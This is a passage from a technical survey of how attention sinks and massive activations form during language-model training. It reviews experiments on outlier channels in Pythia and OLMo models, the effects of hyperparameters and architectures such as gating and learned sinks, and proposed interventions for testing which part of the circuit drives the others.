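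The identity of the largest channels settles early within a run. In the default Pythia-410M run, the three channels that were largest at the end had held the top three ranks since about step 4,000 of 143,000. In the 51M model, the largest channel was first 221, then 308 and finally 207, which stayed largest from about step 5,000. The top three channels were also the same for ten unrelated texts.

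The ranking below the top three was much less stable. In Pythia-410M, the leading channels' ranks at step 8,000 correlated only 0.5 to 0.7 with their final ranks. One channel ranked fourth for a while, then shrank to a small fraction of its former size.

### How the outliers become concentrated

The three largest channels in Pythia-410M accounted for 55 percent of the squared length of the sink token's vector at step 16,000 and 99 percent by the end of training.

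The concentration developed gradually. The three channels grew and later declined slightly, while the channels below them shrank at different times, so isolation, the gap between the leading channels and the rest, kept growing long after separation had levelled off. The three channels gained about 2.9 times as much as the others lost, so training did not simply move a fixed amount of activation between channels.

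The 51M model did not go through this stage. Its eight largest channels each kept between 78 and 89 percent of their peak size, and none clearly stood out. McClendon and colleagues trained it on only 2 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia-410M. Longer training might therefore produce the same concentration in a small model, but the effects of size and training length can't be separated in this comparison.

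This difference limits how far results from the 51M model apply to larger models. All the experiments that change a channel and then resume training use the 51M model, in which many channels are of similar size.

### Attention heads that remain sinks

Xu found that once an attention head became a sink, it was still one at every later checkpoint, whichever threshold Xu used. The number of sink heads grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia 1B, from 11 to 202 in OLMo 1B and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. Xu used at most ten checkpoints per model, so a head could have switched briefly between two of them.

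Induction heads, which copy repeated patterns, were less stable. Xu compared each model's first and final sets of induction heads and found that only about a third of the heads that appeared in either set appeared in both. In OLMo this was because new heads joined, but in the other two models some early heads also stopped performing induction. The two strongest early induction heads in OLMoE at first gave the relevant token more than 150 times the attention predicted by Xu's baseline, but by the end of training they gave it at most three times the baseline.

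A head that stops performing induction doesn't always become a sink. One of those two OLMoE heads switched to attending to earlier copies of the current token, which is another step in copying. Removing it at the end of training still lowered accuracy on the copying test by 3.1 percentage points. Removing a different head that had become a sink lowered it by only 0.3 points, about the same as removing a random head.

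Sinks may persist because the gradients on a head's attention scores become very small once the loop between attention and value vectors has finished. Adam partly compensates for small gradients, so this is probably not the only reason.

### Deleting or doubling a channel

A channel could keep its rank only because nothing disturbs it. McClendon and colleagues tested whether training restores a large channel by changing one in the 51M model and resuming training for 200 to 300 steps. They had to change its writer weights in every layer, because several layers write to the same channel.

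Training rebuilt the massive activation after the writer weights were set to zero, and pulled it back down after they were doubled. A randomly chosen channel with writer weights of similar total size responded less, and training removed only about 20 percent of its excess after doubling.

The random channel had a smaller activation than the largest channel, so comparing the two can't show whether the mechanism is specific to the largest channel. The test that enlarged 16 channels together suggests that the correction after doubling depends on the overall size of the token's vector. That test did not cover deletion, so it doesn't explain why a deleted channel grows back.

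This may happen because the rest of the model still relies on a large value in that channel. Zeroing the weights that write to the channel does not change the key matrices and normalisation gains that read it. Restoring the same channel would then improve the loss faster than building up a new one, which would require changing both the reading and the writing weights.

McClendon and colleagues argue that if developers suppress individual channels, the sink will re-form on different ones, and they cite the seed comparison as confirmation. That comparison shows only that the sink forms on different channels in separate runs. In the deletion experiment, the activation returned to the same channel. To test whether other channels can take over within a run, researchers would have to keep the original one suppressed while training continued.

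### Redundancy among the large channels

The sink can also persist after a channel is removed, even without further training. In Pythia-410M at step 16,000, zeroing one of the three leading channels at every layer lowered average attention to the first token by 0.004 to 0.015. Zeroing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. Removing random channels had almost no effect.

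Normalisation can produce this pattern. Suppose three of 1,024 channels have the value 100 and the rest have the value 1. The three large channels account for 96.7 percent of the vector's squared length. Removing one leaves the other two with 95.1 percent, and RMSNorm scales them up. Removing two leaves the last one with 90.7 percent. The normalised vector loses its dominant component only when all three are removed.

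The measurement used a single text of 256 tokens, at a point in training when other channels still made up 45 percent of the squared length. Removing the three channels at the end of training might have a much larger effect, because by then they make up almost all of the squared length.

### What fine-tuning changes

The attention sink survives fine-tuning well in most models. Gu and colleagues measured similar sink rates before and after chat training, but we can't tell from those rates whether the same weights and channels still produce the sink.

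*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* tracks the extreme weights of OLMo-1B through fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small corrections to selected matrices. The corrections applied only to the attention matrices, so most of the extreme weights could not change, because they are in the down-projections. The average size of the extreme weights changed by only 0.03 percent, but this is little evidence of their stability.

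The same paper has better evidence that the weights act consistently across texts. It reports which down-projection entries produced the largest activations when OLMo-1B processed 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. Nine entries appeared for every sample, and the next most common appeared for 63 percent of samples.

When only OLMo-1B's largest weights were trained (between 100 and 8,192 of them) and the rest were frozen, its accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from about 61 percent to about 25 percent, which is no better than guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen down-projection weights instead raised accuracy to 64 percent, although that control was run only once.

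The paper interprets this as a failure of training super weights. However, the published list contains only two super weights for OLMo-1B, so even the smallest set must have consisted mostly of other large weights. The experiment shows that changing many large weights on their own can disrupt a model, but not how the super weights change when all the weights train together.

### Giving the model a separate place for its answer

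The residual stream is both the model's working memory and the vector from which it predicts the next token. If massive activations exist to protect information from being overwritten, a separate stream for the prediction might make them unnecessary. Vemula (2026) tested this in models with 160 and 290 million parameters in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*.

The modified model has a scratch stream $D$, which layers can write to and erase from, and an answer stream $C$, to which they can only add:

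$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\,P(D_\ell).$$

Here $P$ is a learned map, and the gate $c_\ell$ controls how much of the scratch stream enters the answer stream at each step. By the end of training, the model predicts the next token from $C$ alone. The table shows the results for the larger model. Start-token concentration is the size of the top channel at the first token divided by its average size over all tokens.

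| Stream | Largest channel relative to the median | Start-token concentration | Share of layers with the same top channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard residual stream | 28.3 | 1.01 | 92% |
| Standard, with normalised queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 | 50% |
| Scratch stream | 17.8 | 2.63 | 50% |
| Answer stream | 7.0 | 3.36 | 58% |
| Answer stream, with a stronger penalty on writing | 6.3 | 4.69 | 96% |

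The outlier in the answer stream was smaller than the one in the standard model but more concentrated on the first token. A penalty meant to make the model write to this stream less often increased the concentration further. Vemula concludes that the model rebuilds the outlier in whichever stream it uses for its predictions, and that the outlier therefore has a function.

Copying could also explain this result. The answer stream gets its content from the scratch stream through $P$, which starts training as the identity map. An outlier in the scratch stream would therefore pass into the same channel of the answer stream, and channel 22 was the largest in both streams. The layers also read mainly from the scratch stream, where outliers could still form, so the design did not prevent the model from using them for attention.

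The standard model is also a weak baseline. Its largest channel was no larger at the first token than at other tokens, whereas massive activations are typically larger there. Vemula also trained only one model per configuration.

Other experiments suggest that outliers disappear when a model has another way to serve the same function, such as the learned keys and values that Sun, Chen and colleagues added to GPT-2. In Qiu and colleagues' models, a gate after the normalisation prevented even the early surge of outliers that occurred with learned scaling factors. There is less reason to expect a separate answer stream to remove outliers, because it provides neither a fixed key for attention nor a way to rescale the other channels.

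### Why some channels survive

No measurement so far explains why some of the large channels in Pythia-410M survived and others collapsed. McClendon and colleagues compared the ten largest channels at the end of training with channels that were among the 40 largest at step 16,000 but later lost more than 80 percent of their size. The maintaining forces of the two groups overlapped, and one surviving channel had a negative maintaining force on text from outside the training set.

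They also tested two other explanations, and the results supported neither. The gradients on the weaker channels' writer weights remained comparable to those of the surviving channels. These gradients should have fallen in proportion to $1/\mathrm{RMS}$ if the growing size of the token's vector had reduced the gradient reaching the weaker channels. Across repeated runs of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, the number of surviving channels had about zero correlation with the total attention to the sink. The two should have been related if the model kept only as many channels as its attention sinks required.

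A channel's early size has some predictive value, since the three largest channels at step 4,000 were also the three largest at the end. Small random differences earlier in training may decide which channels grow first. Early size does not explain why the third-largest channel survived when the fourth did not.

Weight decay alone can't explain the collapse. Pythia-410M was trained with a decay coefficient of 0.01 and a peak learning rate of 0.0003. Even if the learning rate had stayed at its peak, decay without opposing gradients would have shrunk a channel's writer weights by only about 32 percent between step 16,000 and the end of training, but the activations of the collapsing channels fell by more than 80 percent. Either the gradients later began to push those weights towards zero, or the same weights came to produce much less activation, as they did in the declining phase of the 51M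 model.

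## Which training and architecture choices change the circuit

The survey's third question is which hyperparameters most strongly influence the development of outlier circuits. Sun, Canziani and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-type model from scratch, then repeated the training dozens of times, changing one thing each time.

Their sink rate counts a head if any position in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30 percent of the attention on average, whereas Gu and colleagues counted only heads that favour the first token. The training budget is unclear because the text gives 100 billion tokens, but the listed settings give 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, or 10 billion in total. The paper reports one result per setting and no repeat runs, so some of the smaller differences below may be due to chance.

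### Learning rate, weight decay and length of training

The baseline has a peak learning rate of 0.0003, which falls to a tenth of that by the end, a weight decay of 0.1 and a $\beta_2$ of 0.95. ($\beta_2$ sets how slowly AdamW's running average $V$ forgets old gradients.)

| Change to the training | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Peak learning rate 0.000075 | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
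| Peak learning rate 0.00015 | 10.7 | 31.8% | 2,251 |
| Peak learning rate 0.0006 | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| Peak learning rate 0.0012 | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
| Learning rate stays at its peak | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| $\beta_2$ of 0.9 | 10.1 | 49.0% | 2,832 |
| $\beta_2$ of 0.999 | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |
| Twice as many tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

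Sun, Canziani and colleagues treat the sink rate as a sign of how well the optimisation went, because poor settings tend to lower it. The perplexities give this only limited support, since three runs that ended at a perplexity of 10.7 had sink rates of 20.9, 31.8 and 56.8 percent.

The sum of the learning rates over all steps, which limits how far AdamW can move the weights, fits the table better. From the lowest peak learning rate up to the baseline, each doubling of this sum adds 13 or 14 percentage points to the sink rate. Three other runs have about twice the baseline's sum, because of a higher peak, a constant learning rate or more steps, and their sink rates are between 51.5 and 63.3 percent. Roughly equal gains per doubling would fit the analysis of the Bigram-Backcopy task, in which the attention score grows logarithmically with training time.

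This can't be the whole explanation, because the highest learning rate breaks the pattern, and Gu and colleagues found that small learning rates produced fewer sinks even with more training steps to compensate. The size of each step therefore seems to matter as well as the total. In Peng and colleagues' runs, the sink rate varied erratically between neighbouring learning rates, so one run per setting is weak evidence for a smooth curve.

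Removing weight decay more than tripled the largest activation. The balance model from the 51M experiments can account for much of this. It predicts that after 50,000 steps of this schedule, the norm of the writer weights would be about 1.4 times as large without decay. The feed-forward amplifier multiplies its input by gate, up and down weights, so if all three grew by that factor, the output would be 2.9 times as large, compared with the observed ratio of 3.2. With only 5,000 steps, the same rough calculation gives a factor of 1.1, which suggests that the larger token budget is the correct one.

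The sink rate fell without weight decay, even though the activations were larger. As Sun, Canziani and colleagues also point out, larger activations add little to attention once one channel dominates the normalised vector. The sink rate may have fallen because the weights grow to a larger norm without decay. A step of the same size then changes their direction less, so the run behaves as if its learning rate were lower. Gu and colleagues also found that stronger decay produced more sink heads in their small model, until it was strong enough to harm training.

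Doubling the number of tokens raised the sink rate by 17 points but halved the largest activation. The balance model predicts a slight increase in that activation, so the drop looks more like the unexplained decline in the 51M model, which happened while the writer weights kept growing.

At a $\beta_2$ of 0.95, the average $V$ covers about the last 20 steps, and at 0.999 about the last 1,000. The longer average keeps old, large gradients in AdamW's denominator, which makes the current steps smaller. This might be why the run with 0.999 falls between the runs with the two lowest learning rates on both sink rate and activation size, but nobody has tested this explanation.

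### The training text and the positions that count towards the loss

Gu and colleagues also found that sinks appeared only when the training set was large enough. With a small one, the model overfitted and the sinks largely disappeared. The effect of the extra tokens in the 7B experiment is consistent with this, but the two experiments aren't equivalent, because Gu and colleagues changed how much distinct text the model saw in a fixed number of steps, whereas Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained for longer.

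The distribution of the text affects where the sink sits. When Gu and colleagues put the same token at the second or third position of every training text, that position became the sink. End-of-text tokens can have a similar effect. When Kim and colleagues replaced the token a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through an input with an end-of-text token, the new token became the strongest sink in 88 to 95 percent of cases. The sink rate used by Sun, Canziani and colleagues counts both the first and second positions, so it would hardly change if the sink moved from the first to the second.

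The table shows what happened when only some positions counted towards the loss, which limits where the model learns to predict.

| Positions in the loss | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 (baseline) | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
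| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

The maximum length hardly affects the sink rate, but leaving out the early positions nearly eliminates the measured sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction. Sink heads mostly attend to nearby tokens, and the first token absorbs attention that would otherwise go to distant text.

The low sink rates may not describe how the heads behave at position 3,000, because they come from 64-token texts, which the last four models never learned to predict.

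The growth of the activations is harder to dismiss. One possible cause is that the training loss no longer includes the prediction at the first position. In an ordinary model, late layers cancel the massive activation before the output, and that prediction gets worse if they don't. When the loss doesn't penalise a worse prediction there, the first token's vector can grow more freely. Sun, Canziani and colleagues do not report whether the late layers of these models still cancel the activation.

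Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, also tested the training objective, using much smaller models with about 1 million parameters. They report that changing only the objective removed almost all of the sink. However, a gate that removes sinks from large models did not have its usual effect at that size, so the result may not carry over to larger models.

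### Feed-forward parts, normalisation and head size

Sun, Canziani and colleagues then kept the training recipe fixed and changed the model. The baseline has 32 attention heads per layer, each with 128 dimensions.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Two-layer feed-forward part with GeLU | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
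| Single linear layer as feed-forward part | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention in place of feed-forward parts | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| 32 heads of 8 dimensions | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| 512 heads of 8 dimensions | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
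| 128 heads of 32 dimensions | 10.3 | 41.1% | 1,916 |
| 16 heads of 256 dimensions | 10.1 | 52.1% | 3,429 |
| Input-dependent gate per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Input-dependent gate per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One input-dependent gate for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Fixed learned gate per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Gate that depends only on position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |

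In a trained Llama model, the feed-forward part produces massive activations by multiplying two projections of its input. This multiplication isn't required, since the GeLU version has only one such projection and its largest activation is almost as big. Models with linear layers or attention alone build up smaller values over many layers. All three alternatives had more sink heads than the baseline.

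Qiu and colleagues changed the amplifier more gently, replacing the SiLU function with a sigmoid in models with 2 billion parameters. A sigmoid's output stays between 0 and 1, so the gate can no longer multiply one large value by another. The largest final activation fell from 6,000 to 1,300, and the loss rose by 0.011. In models with gated attention, the same replacement lowered the loss by 0.002. The effect of limiting the amplifier on the loss thus depends on what else the model can use to control its attention.

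The extra normalisation limits how much each block can add. With 4,096 channels and gains of one, RMSNorm can't output more than 64 in any channel, so a single block could no longer add a value in the thousands. Reaching 520 would take at least nine such blocks, or larger gains.

The most extreme variant also drops the input normalisation except for queries and keys. Its largest activation is 92, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer from this that models produce massive activations mainly to influence queries and keys. But without normalisation, a huge channel would also reach the value matrices and feed-forward parts at full size and could do damage there. Training might keep the activations small for that reason alone.

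Head size has one of the largest effects on the sink rate. The fairest comparison holds the total size of the attention part fixed, since adding dimensions to each head would otherwise increase it. When that total is divided among fewer, larger heads, the sink rate rises from 11.0 percent with 8 dimensions per head to 52.1 percent with 256. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest that a larger head has more room to separate the sink key from ordinary keys.

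The arithmetic of attention scores points the same way. If queries and keys both have length $\sqrt d$, then

$$\frac{q\cdot k}{\sqrt d} = \sqrt d\,\cos\theta \le \sqrt d,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Suppose that the last token of a 64-token text gives every other token a score of zero. To put 30 percent of its attention on the first token, it needs a score of about 3.3 there. A head with 8 dimensions can reach only 2.8, even with perfect alignment. With 16 dimensions the cosine has to be 0.82, and with 128 it has to be only 0.29. Training can lengthen the queries and keys, so small heads aren't barred from forming sinks, but larger heads need much less precise alignment.

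### Gates that depend on the current token

A gate multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 before the output enters the residual stream:

$$\tilde y_i = \sigma(x_i W_g)\odot y_i.$$

Here $y_i$ is the ordinary output at token $i$, $x_i$ is the input to the attention part, $W_g$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. When a head has no useful output at token $i$, it can set its gate near zero instead of attending to a token with a small value vector.

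*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this design. According to Rizwan and colleagues, the gating lowered attention to the first token in a 15-billion-parameter model from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. These percentages are close to the 7B sink rates only by coincidence, because they are shares of attention and the sink rates are shares of heads.

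In the 7B experiments, a fixed learned gate, or one that depends only on position, leaves most sinks in place because it can't close a head for one token and open it for the next. A gate that depends on the current representation can do this, but when all heads share one such gate, 31.2 percent of heads still have a sink, presumably because different heads need to switch off at different tokens. Similarly, a shared gate in the 2025 paper produced small activations but left 30.1 percent of attention on the first token.

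Kim and colleagues tracked the effect through training in a second, gated version of their Pythia-410M model. Averaged across layers, the gated model's largest activation never exceeded 69.4, whereas the ungated model's reached 320. The gate therefore prevents most of the growth, rather than only helping the model remove large activations later.

At the end of training, the ungated model's gradient on the first token's value vector was 25.4 times the average for other tokens, compared with 5.7 times in the gated model. The gate lowers this gradient by weakening the sink and by scaling down the gradients that pass back through the attention output. To isolate the second effect, Kim and colleagues used a different gated model, with 1 billion parameters. They kept its attention weights and incoming gradients fixed and recalculated the first token's gradient as if the gate were fully open. The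 actual gradient was far smaller than the recalculated one in every layer.

Gated attention is a poor test of what causes massive activations because it removes the need for a constant key and cuts the gradients at the same time. V-scale separates these two possible causes better because it cuts the gradients but keeps the sinks.

### Learned sinks

OpenAI's gpt-oss models give each attention head a learned number $b$ that competes with the tokens for attention. With $s_{ij}$ for the score that token $i$ gives token $j$, the attention weights become

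$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b}+\sum_{m\le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

The attention weights on real tokens no longer have to add up to one. Qiu and colleagues report that these models have no attention sinks or massive activations on real tokens.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, had less success with the same idea. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot model with 10 billion parameters and a learned sink of this kind in every head. The learned sink took most of the sink attention in some heads, but the first token remained the dominant sink in others. Perplexity did not consistently improve, and the company left the learned sink out of its final design.

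The two reports may differ partly because they measured attention differently. Qiu and colleagues averaged their attention maps over layers, which can hide a few heads that still attend mostly to the first token, whereas Lai and colleagues looked at individual heads. The number $b$ is the same for every token, but a first-token key can match some queries more strongly than others, which gives the head finer control over when to switch off. Some heads may have kept using the first token for this reason, though neither group tested it.

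The MiniMax model also shows that sinks persist when attention is sparse. Each query can attend to only 16 blocks of 128 tokens, and a small learned selector chooses the blocks. Lai and colleagues at first forced the selector to include the first block of the text. When they removed that rule, the selector still gave this block a high probability in all layers and heads.

### Models with few softmax layers

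Many recent models replace most of their attention layers with linear attention, which summarises the earlier text in a matrix of fixed size. A basic version updates this matrix $S_t$ at each token by

$$S_t = F_t S_{t-1} + k_t^\top v_t,$$

where $F_t$ controls how much of the old content remains. There is no softmax and no fixed sum that the weights have to reach. In the 2-billion-parameter experiments of Qiu and colleagues, the largest activation was 510 with linear attention alone, 1,800 with one softmax layer in four and 6,000 with softmax attention throughout.

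In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied where large activations occur in models that mix linear and softmax attention. They compared five kinds of linear attention at two model sizes, each with one softmax layer in twelve. In at least 99.4 percent of cases, the sink token's largest activation within a stretch of linear layers occurred in the last layer before softmax attention.

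In one such activation that was traced in detail, layer 11 wrote a large value into one channel at one token, the softmax heads of layer 12 used that token as a sink, and layer 12 then wrote a value of opposite sign that cancelled most of the first. The same sequence occurs in an ordinary Llama model, but there it spans about thirty layers instead of two.

The activation falls less between softmax layers when those layers are closer together. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, it stayed at 18 percent of the neighbouring peaks when one layer in twelve was a softmax layer, and at 78 percent when one in three was. The long plateau in ordinary transformers may therefore exist because every layer across it has softmax heads that read the same constant key.

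The strongest evidence comes from 340-million-parameter models that Su, Sun and colleagues trained with a single softmax layer placed early, in the middle or late. The activation peak moved with the layer. When the layer was in the middle, the peak was visible at the first checkpoint, after 1 billion tokens. Only the layer's position differed between these runs, so softmax attention must determine where in the network the activation forms. The experiment doesn't show whether this is because the layer's heads benefit from a constant key or because its gradients push the activation up.

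Gates on the softmax layer made the peak much smaller but did not eliminate it, and the remaining peak became more visible as training went on. Removing the linear layers' existing gates increased the peak only moderately, even though this changed many more layers.

The few large values in these models still affect their accuracy. When Su, Sun and colleagues set the first token's four largest values to zero before every softmax layer in six of the models, average accuracy over ten tasks fell from 51.6 to 29.4 percent.

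### How tightly the parts depend on each other

Only the input-dependent gates per channel or per head and the model with 32 heads of 8 dimensions come close to suppressing both sinks and massive activations. If the two sustained each other in a single loop, suppressing either should suppress both, but DynamicTanh leaves many sinks and only small activations. Without weight decay, the activations are far larger and the sinks fewer, and the models trained only on late positions have enormous activations and almost no measured sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks and massive activations usually occur together because of common design choices, not because either requires the other.

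A lower maximum activation doesn't by itself show that the circuit is absent, because an activation doesn't have to reach the thousands to give a token a constant key. In the earlier worked example, a value of 100 was enough to draw 90 percent of the attention. The model with extra normalisation has a largest activation of 520, so it may contain the same circuit at a smaller scale. Ruling this out would require knowing the size of the token's other channels, or a test that sets the large activation to zero.

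DynamicTanh is a better test because it prevents one large channel from shrinking the others. The sink rate with DynamicTanh was still 61.0 percent, so heads can concentrate attention on one token without that mechanism. Force-sink Masking, which gives the first position its own channels, led to the same conclusion.

The loop between attention and the value vector doesn't depend on the size of the residual stream, so it could sustain the sinks in all of these models. Massive activations would then be an extra feature that pre-norm models develop because their normalisation makes it useful and nothing limits its growth. The runs trained on late positions are the hardest to reconcile with this account, because their activations grew very large although few sinks appeared on the test texts.

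### What comparisons of finished models leave out

Most of these experiments measure a model only once, at the end of training, so a smaller final activation could mean that the activation grew more slowly, peaked lower or declined further after its peak. In the 2-billion-parameter baseline of Qiu and colleagues, the largest activation exceeded 40,000 during training and ended at 6,000. In the version with a sigmoid, it peaked at about 10,000 and ended at 1,300.

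The learning-rate schedule further complicates comparisons of models' largest activations. In a gated model with 24.6 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues saw outliers, mostly the kind that occurs at nearly every token, grow quickly and then shrink as the learning rate fell. Two 7B runs with different schedules may therefore differ in their largest activations partly because they stopped training at different stages of a similar decline.

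Kim and colleagues tested Softpick, a replacement for softmax whose weights don't have to add up to one, both in a finished model and during training. When they put it into a finished 1-billion-parameter model, keeping the model's scores and values fixed, the average attention to the most attended tokens fell by only 1.7 percent. This attention differed by a factor of 24 between two separate 340-million-parameter models, one trained with softmax and the other with Softpick. The Softpick model almost never gave the first token the highest score, whereas the softmax-trained 1-billion-parameter model did so for 79 to 94 percent of queries in the layers with sinks. The choice of normalisation thus acts mainly by shaping queries and keys during training, but comparing finished models can't show when this happens.

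## Experiments that would answer the open questions

Several authors have described work that would show when each part of the circuit forms and which part drives the others. In their survey, Su and colleagues call for systematic causal interventions and studies of training. Xu wants more closely spaced Pythia checkpoints between steps 512 and 3,000, the interval in which both induction heads and attention sinks appear. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) suggests that linking circuits to phases of training may require intervening during training. McClendon and colleagues have not tested whether a sink forms again when it has no channel to use. Chen, Lin and Yao leave open the effects of mixture-of-experts designs, the optimiser, the data and numerical precision.

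These requests name topics, not protocols. The designs below are proposals, except where a named paper supplies the method.

### A base run and its controls

Most of the experiments could start from one model that researchers train with several seeds and save often. 410 million parameters would be a good size, because Kim and colleagues saw both the sink and the large activations develop within 15 billion tokens in the Pythia-410M architecture. A run of 20 billion tokens should therefore cover the onset of both.

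The number of steps matters too, because weight decay acts at every step. In the balance model, writer weights approach their limit over about $1/(2\eta\lambda)$ steps. Pythia-410M's peak learning rate of 0.0003 and decay of 0.01 give about 167,000 steps, which is longer than its training run. A 20-billion-token run with the same settings would last only 9,500 steps, so changing the decay would have almost no visible effect.

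The recipe that Chen, Lin and Yao used for their 0.3B model suits the purpose better. It uses 1.05 million tokens per step, a peak learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1. The time scale at the peak rate is then 5,000 steps, and training on 20 billion tokens takes about 19,000 steps.

McClendon and colleagues provide most of the controls. They saved the weights and optimiser state of their 51M model every 500 steps. They ran an unaltered fork with the same data order alongside each altered one, because the model keeps changing even without the alteration. If the gap between a doubled channel and its control closes, that may be partly because the control moved, so they report each fork's path as well as the gap.

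Comparison channels should have activations of similar size, since almost every property that McClendon and colleagues measured varies with size. Twice they found clear differences between groups of channels, but the differences disappeared in larger samples, so they now require at least ten channels per group. To judge whether the largest channel is unusual for its size, they fit the trend only to much smaller channels, because including the next-largest channels can distort the trend and make the largest one falsely appear to be an exception.

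Measurements on early checkpoints need 32-bit precision, because Xu's attention ratios became undefined in 16-bit at the start of Pythia's training. Thresholds also need to be tested against chance. Xu calibrated the induction threshold by measuring attention ratios for random positions at five Pythia 1B checkpoints. The 99th percentile of these ratios stayed between 1.45 and 2.08, while the maximum ranged from 7 to 768. A threshold for sinks could be set the same way, using the 99th percentile rather than the maximum.

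Researchers who choose a new layer, token or threshold at each checkpoint should also report results with all three held fixed. McClendon and colleagues pick the layer with the highest ratio at each Pythia checkpoint, so a jump in the ratio between checkpoints can come from a change of layer.

### Which part changes first

If sinks drive the activations, as Chen, Lin and Yao argue, attention to the first token should rise first, then the gradients at that token, then the activations. If the activations create the sink, they should grow before that attention rises. If attention and the value vector drive each other in a loop, they should change together while the activations are still ordinary.

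Finished models show only the order of layers within a forward pass, so we can't use them to infer the order in which the circuit's parts form during training. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* reports that activations jump two layers before attention does in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama.

The proposed test would train five seeds and measure every part of the circuit together, every 20 steps up to step 4,000 and less often afterwards. In each layer, it would record each head's average attention to the first token, the norms of the writer weights, and the largest down-projection entries. It would also record the first token's value-vector length, gradient, RMS, and largest and median channels, with the two channel values kept separate. Storing the raw values would let researchers try different thresholds later.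 A probe of 24 texts with 512 tokens each is only about 1 percent of a training batch, so the measurements would add almost no compute.

The log can also test gradient pressure directly. For the feed-forward part of one layer, the gradient on the writer weights $w_c$ of channel $c$ is a sum over tokens:

$$\nabla_{w_c} L = \sum_t \delta_{t,c}\, z_t,$$

where $z_t$ holds the hidden-unit values at token $t$ and $\delta_{t,c}$ is the gradient on what the layer adds to channel $c$ there. An ordinary backward pass already computes the first token's term, $\delta_{1,c}\,z_1$. Averaging that term over recent steps and dividing it by AdamW's $\sqrt V$ gives the first token's share of the push on the weights. If gradient pressure causes the growth, this share should be large and keep its sign from step to step before the activation becomes extreme.

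A change seems to start later in a noisy measure than in a clean one, which can make onset dates misleading to compare. One remedy is to date each onset to the training step after which the first token's value stays outside the range found at other positions. For writer weights, the range would come from other channels.

A consistent order in all five seeds, with gaps clearly longer than 20 steps, would show which part forms first. If two parts were equally likely to come first, there would be only a 1 in 32 chance that all five seeds matched a prediction made in advance. If the order varies, the parts probably grow together, and only interventions can separate them.

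### Blocking one link at a time

Even a consistent order would not prove that the earlier part causes the later one, so each proposed fork changes one link. The forks start from three checkpoints (just before, during and after onset, which is dated separately for each seed) and run for 2,000 steps. The table gives the results that two simple accounts predict for forks that start before onset.

| Change in the fork | If sinks drive the activations | If activations drive the sinks |
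|---|---|---|
| Hold attention to the first token low | Activations stay small | Activations grow as in the control |
| Raise attention to the first token early | Activations grow early | No early growth |
| Weaken gradients through the first token's value vector | Sink forms, activations stay small | Both develop as in the control |
| Cap the writer weights | Sink forms, activations stay small | Sink stays weak |
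| Add a gate to each head | Both stay small | Sink stays weak, activations may grow |

The most informative pair of experiments would hold attention to the sink low in one training run and cap the writer weights in another. If low attention stops the outlier activations but the cap leaves the sink intact, sinks drive activations. If the cap stops the sink but low attention leaves the activations intact, that would support the view that activations drive sinks. If low attention weakens the activations and the cap weakens the sink, the two sustain each other. If neither happens, they develop separately. Repeating both interventions in runs branched from a checkpoint after onset would show whether the same links are still necessary once the circuit exists.

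The training code can hold attention to the first token at a chosen level by adjusting an offset to that token's score in each head at every step. The sink may then move to another token, so the measurements have to cover all positions.

For the gradients, Chen, Lin and Yao have already published a method, which they applied from the start of training. Their backward-only control replaces each value vector $v$ with

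$$\hat v = \mathrm{sg}(v) + \phi v - \mathrm{sg}(\phi v), \qquad \phi = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2+C}.$$

The stop-gradient function sg returns its input but acts as a constant in the backward pass. The last two terms cancel in the forward pass, so only the gradients change. When a value vector's squared length equals $C$, the control halves every gradient component perpendicular to that vector. Because $C$ starts at the typical squared length, the control at first weakens the gradients of ordinary tokens too.

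A more selective version would change only the first token:

$$\hat v_1 = \mathrm{sg}(v_1) + s\,\big(v_1-\mathrm{sg}(v_1)\big).$$

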